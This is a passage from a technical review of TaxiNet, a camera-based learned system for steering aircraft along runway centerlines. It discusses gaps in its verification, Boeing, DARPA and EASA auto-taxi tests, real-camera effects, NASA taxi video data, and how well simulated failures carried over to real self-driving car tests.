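None of these results covers the shadows or the runway intersection that caused failures in 2020. Watson and colleagues' dark images come closest, but they show dim light rather than shadows. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. The later reachability studies suggest that the small network in Katz and colleagues' proof works in shadows anyway, but the proof itself doesn't establish this.

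The probabilistic method could cover an intersection fairly easily. An engineer would collect labeled images there, build a third chain in addition to the bright and dark ones, and calculate the risk of failure on a run that passes through all three. The scenario program from 2020 could produce the images in the simulator. Shadows would need several chains, because the 2020 scores rose and fell as the shadow moved across the image.

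Adding shadows to a surrogate would be harder. The sun's height is an obvious latent variable, but the latent variables in the 2026 world model rescale and shift whole layers of the picture. That works well for a change in brightness, but probably much less well for a shadow moving across the runway.

Intersections are a problem even for methods that don't learn their image models from data. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) calculates what a marking of known shape must look like from each position and uses this to train a network with a guaranteed error bound, but the guarantee holds only when the whole marking is in view.

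Where the runway markings disappear, a faithful surrogate would generate nearly the same image for an aircraft on the centerline as for one 3 m to the side. The verifier would then have to allow for a wrong correction at every step until the markings return, so it should fail to prove the aircraft safe. That result would be correct for the original TaxiNet, which often left the runway there.

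## Tests with real images and real aircraft

Fremont and colleagues obtained all their TaxiNet results, including the 55% and 86% pass rates, in the X-Plane simulator. There appears to be no published test of the retrained networks with real camera images or on a real aircraft, so it is unclear whether they would still outperform the original network on an actual runway.

Boeing has tested related technology on real aircraft but has published no failure rates. The best measurements of whether simulated failures also happen in reality come from tests of a self-driving car, where researchers used the same tools as on TaxiNet.

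### The live exercise for DARPA

The first phase of the Assured Autonomy programme ended with a live exercise on Boeing's small test aircraft. According to DARPA, the assurance software detected an obstacle while the aircraft was taxiing and steered the aircraft around it. When the camera feed was noisy or obscured, the software stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. The software also detected other anomalies that could have made the learned component behave incorrectly.

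So the monitors worked on a moving aircraft in at least some cases. DARPA does not say how many runs, false alarms or missed faults there were, or which network steered the aircraft. It may well have been a version of TaxiNet, since Boeing supplied TaxiNet for the programme's centerline-tracking problem.

The exercise provides little evidence about the failures of 2020. A covered or noisy camera is fairly easy to detect because the whole picture looks wrong. At a runway intersection or on a clear afternoon, the picture is sharp and normal, and only the network's estimate is wrong. DARPA also describes VerifAI as a design-stage tool and credits the safe responses during operation to a separate method, an "eyes-closed" safety kernel, so the exercise tested the monitoring more than the retraining.

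*Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes a later DARPA-funded flight that demonstrated a learned path planner, not TaxiNet. The 2021 demonstration used a Cessna Caravan at Grant County International Airport, the airport simulated in the taxiing tests of Stanford's small network. The planner found a path around another aircraft in flight, using the positions, speeds and headings of the two aircraft and no camera images. In more than 10,000 simulations, it avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route 98% of the time. The paper leaves the flight data to a separate publication.

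### The Caravan at Moffett Field

In 2025 Boeing taxied a Cessna Caravan automatically at Moffett Federal Airfield, part of NASA's Ames Research Center in California. Boeing wanted to improve safety, because ground operations, including taxiing, account for more than 10% of deaths in commercial airplane accidents.

Boeing (2025) describes two technologies being tested. "Digital taxi" gives pilots their taxi instructions as text and maps, which are harder to misunderstand than speech over the radio. "Auto taxi" combines these instructions with information from sensors and steers the airplane.

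Engineers in a trailer near the runway transcribed the taxi instructions and sent them to the aircraft. The pilot, the flight test director and two more engineers on board checked and confirmed each instruction. In some runs the crew then taxied by hand. In others they switched on auto taxi, let the onboard software steer, and largely kept their hands off the controls. NASA reports that in the autonomous runs the aircraft followed the instructions to the runway without additional pilot inputs.

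Neither organization names the sensors, which is a serious gap for anyone interested in TaxiNet. An aircraft could follow a centerline by detecting the paint with a camera, or by using precise GPS and a stored map. Shadows and missing markings would cause problems only for the camera-based system.

The two published accounts also omit the number of runs, the distances from the centerline and how often a pilot had to take over. In June 2025 Boeing was still analyzing the data and video to determine whether everything had worked as designed. The test conditions were easy. Boeing calls them "pristine" and simulated normal airport activity digitally. It planned to test in a more realistic setting later.

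### The project with EASA

The Caravan tests are part of a project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in Europe (Warwick, *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*). Warwick describes the taxi system as based on machine learning. The project uses a concrete example to work out what a regulator should require of such a system.

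When Boeing announced the project in 2023, it described a machine-learning subsystem that detects and classifies objects and markings, and a control subsystem that operates the nosewheel steering, thrust and brakes. Pilots supervise both. TaxiNet also separates learned perception from control, but its task is much smaller than that of the newer system, which is meant to take an aircraft all the way from the gate to the runway.

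According to Inside Unmanned Systems' summary of EASA guidance, the system receives a taxi clearance by radio, reads it back, plans a route and follows it. It detects obstacles with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and engineers can add cameras to help classify them. The crew can override or disconnect the system at any time. In 2020, TaxiNet had one camera and no pilot to take over.

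EASA (2025) lists the project in a conference agenda as BEACON, "Investigation of an auto-taxiing AI-based system". No source identifies it as TaxiNet under another name. One of the four Boeing presenters, Dragos Margineantu, co-wrote the 2020 TaxiNet paper and the 2023 paper on avoiding air traffic. Boeing has probably carried over what it learned, but Margineantu's involvement in both projects doesn't show that the systems use the same network.

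Under the same EASA guidance, an applicant would also have to define the conditions in which the system will operate, use separate and independent data sets for training, validation and testing, and document a check of the trained model's robustness. Fremont and colleagues' scenario program would be a good start on defining the conditions, since it lists them and their ranges precisely. The data requirement would be harder to meet. Fresh random draws from the program are independent of the training images, but they represent X-Plane, and an applicant would need to show that they also represent a real airport.

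Robustness is hard to demonstrate even for simpler systems. One of EASA's worked examples is a network that predicts how fast aircraft climb, and its robustness check had not yet been done.

Boeing presented BEACON at EASA's conference in Cologne in August 2025, but there appears to be no final public report. EASA's rules on AI are also changing. In November 2025 the agency opened its first consultation on AI, as Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*. The consultation, the first part of a two-stage proposal, covered AI that assists people or works in a team with them. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that by September 2026 the agency was moving toward requirements for specific domains of aviation.

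A taxi system is unlikely to be the first AI system to win approval. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, writes that runway overrun warning systems will probably come first, followed by traffic detection. A wrong position estimate can steer an aircraft into the grass, which is more serious than the nuisance of a false warning.

Airbus has also tested automated ground operations with its Optimate demonstrator, which finished a three-year campaign in 2026 with 500 hours on the tarmac (Comoglio, 2026, *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign*). This is about 15 times as long as the 4,000 simulated runs of 2020 combined, but the hours alone do not give a failure rate. Even if the demonstrator had made no serious errors, the true error rate could be as high as one in about 170 hours, at 95% confidence.

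### What a real camera does to the picture

A real camera on a wing shakes and gets dirty, but X-Plane's virtual camera does so only if programmed to. Boeing's *Aircraft positioning on a taxiway*, a patent for estimating CTE from wing cameras, lists disturbances that engineers can add to training images to prepare a network for such conditions. They include vertical jitter and rotation, because the wing moves during taxiing, as well as lens flare, blur, random noise and changes in brightness.

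Exposure may cause the most trouble. A camera can record only a limited range of brightness at once, so when a low sun is in view, a setting that preserves detail in the sky can turn the pavement nearly black. In the NASA team's simulations of ACT, changes in brightness and contrast alone were enough to send the aircraft into the grass.

Dirt is also more varied on a real lens. The black square that represented dirt in the NASA tests hides only what is behind it. A greasy smudge blurs a wider area, and in sunlight it can spread a haze over most of the image.

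The runway surface also changes. Paint fades and tires leave rubber on it, so the line stands out less from the pavement. Water darkens the pavement in some places and makes it mirror-like in others, where it can reflect the sky as brightly as white paint. That could be a particular problem for Stanford's small network, which keeps only the brightest pixels in each block. These are reasons to expect errors, but there seem to be no published tests of how worn paint or real wet pavement affects any of the taxiing networks.

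Some of the 2020 failures could also disappear with real images. If X-Plane draws shadows darker or sharper than they really are, the original network might do better with real afternoon shadows than with simulated ones. The failure at the intersection is easier to check, because a photograph of the real crossing would show whether the painted lines are missing there too.

### Boeing's patented design

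The patent addresses several of TaxiNet's weaknesses without naming TaxiNet. Its system uses a camera on each wing, which should reduce the difference in results between the left and right sides of the runway that several teams found with a single camera. It crops out the sky and the propeller, and it uses visible parts of the aircraft, such as the engine cowling, to correct for a camera that has shifted. The training data pairs real images with positions from high-accuracy GPS, whereas in 2020 the training data came from X-Plane.

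It also smooths the estimates over time with a Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with the earlier ones. A simplified version might give the newest estimate a weight of 20% and the previous output 80%. If one estimate is wrong by 3 m, the output moves by only 0.6 m and then recovers. If ten estimates in a row are wrong by 3 m in the same direction, the output ends up wrong by 2.7 m. Such a filter would help with a brief error from a patch of glare, but much less with a long stretch of hidden markings.

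A patent is a description of a design, and this one contains no test results.

### NASA's taxi videos

*Computer Vision Dataset for Aircraft Taxi Operations*, by Horn and Brown, is a public collection of more than 33 hours of forward-facing taxi video from two NASA research aircraft, a DC-8 jet and a P-3 Orion turboprop. The 4,000 simulated runs of 2020 lasted about as long in total.

Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so the videos are much less varied than their length suggests. They show 310 ground movements, some of them takeoff or landing rolls, and half lasted between about 4 and 8.5 minutes. But the aircraft visited airports around the world (22 according to the abstract, 26 according to the results), whereas the 2020 tests used one runway.

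The videos include many conditions that simulators tend to leave out. Of the 310 movements, 250 took place in the day or evening and 60 at night, when the camera recorded in black and white. Horn and Brown also labeled the videos that had rain, smudges on the camera or compression artifacts, which are blocky distortions that appear when software shrinks a video file.

The main shortcoming for TaxiNet's task is the lack of CTE labels. The flight logs contain latitude and longitude, so a researcher with an accurate map of the centerline could calculate the aircraft's distance from it. But ordinary GPS can be off by a meter or more, which is at least two-thirds of Boeing's 1.5 m limit. Horn and Brown also matched the logs to the video only to within one second. An aircraft moving at 5 m/s and pointing 10° away from the line moves almost 0.9 m sideways in that time.

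Even with perfect labels, recorded video would allow only single-image tests, not closed-loop tests. Pilots also generally stay close to the line, so the videos probably contain very few views from 7 m away. TaxiNet would probably need retraining before it could use the videos, since it was trained on images from a camera on the right wing of a different aircraft.

If a network's largest errors on the real videos also occurred at intersections and in poor light, the causes identified in 2020 would be much more convincing.

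### How often simulated failures recurred with a real car

The nearest thing to a measurement of how well simulated failures carry over to the real world comes from tests of a self-driving car. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used Scenic and VerifAI to find dangerous situations in a simulator, then staged them on a test track in California. Some of the team also worked on TaxiNet, and the same DARPA programme paid for part of the work.

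In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates in the road and then walks on. The tests varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. The center of the car was required to stay more than 2.5 m from the center of the pedestrian. The car violated this requirement in 2% of 1,294 simulated tests.

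The team picked seven of these tests and repeated each several times on the track, with a real Lincoln sedan running the Apollo self-driving software and a dummy pulled on a platform.

| Result in simulation | Number of cases | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with safe cases all around | 2 | 5 | 0 |

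So 5 of 8 runs of the simulated failures were unsafe in reality, and 14 of 15 runs of the simulated passes were safe. If the simulator had been useless for predicting the outcome, a split at least this uneven would have come up by chance less than 1% of the time. (This treats all 23 runs as independent, which is generous because they repeat only seven cases.)

The simulation also saved a lot of work. Eight people needed half a day to set up the track, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes. If real failures were as rare as simulated ones, 23 randomly chosen runs would most likely have included none.

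With only eight runs, the true share of these simulated failures that recur could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%.

The margins in the simulator were a poor match for those on the track. In one case the car stayed 5.85 m from the pedestrian in the simulator but came within 1.94 m on the track. In another, the minimum distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m over five runs. Even one of the clearly safe cases came within 29 cm of the limit in one run. A simulator's robustness score may therefore be reasonably good for identifying dangerous conditions but poor for predicting how dangerous they are.

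Some of the variation came from starting the dummy by hand after a countdown, because the platform could not start it automatically. To separate this from errors in the simulator, Fremont and colleagues took the timings from four track runs and simulated each run five times. The simulated paths looked similar to the real ones but still differed substantially, and the team concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to give guarantees about the real car. The five simulations of a single run also differed from one another, although they used identical settings.

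### Why the car results apply only partly to TaxiNet

An unsafe run on the track didn't necessarily have the same cause as the corresponding unsafe run in the simulator. The team traced the six unsafe track runs to one perception failure, one wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path and four cases of bad planning, in which the car alternated between yielding and overtaking. Two track runs of the same simulated failure had different causes. By contrast, every TaxiNet failure that the 2020 team rechecked came from perception.

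The car also detected obstacles with lidar, which supplies its own light, so the shadows and dim morning light that caused TaxiNet's errors would hardly affect it. The track tests therefore provide almost no evidence about whether failures found with a simulated camera also occur with a real one, which is the main uncertainty about the 2020 results.

The simulators may also differ in quality. For the car, the developers scanned the track with lidar and covered the model with tens of thousands of photographs of the site. TaxiNet's tests used a general-purpose flight simulator, and Fremont and colleagues do not report comparing its runway images with photographs.

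If the pass rates on a real runway were also 55% and 86%, a similar experiment with TaxiNet would need about 33 runs with each network to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the car team's pace, testing would take 11 to 17 hours. A safety pilot would have to take over before the aircraft reached the runway's edge, so the test would count interventions instead of runway departures. The pilot couldn't switch off the aircraft's shadow as the 2020 team did, but runs on clear and overcast afternoons would allow a rough version of the same comparison.
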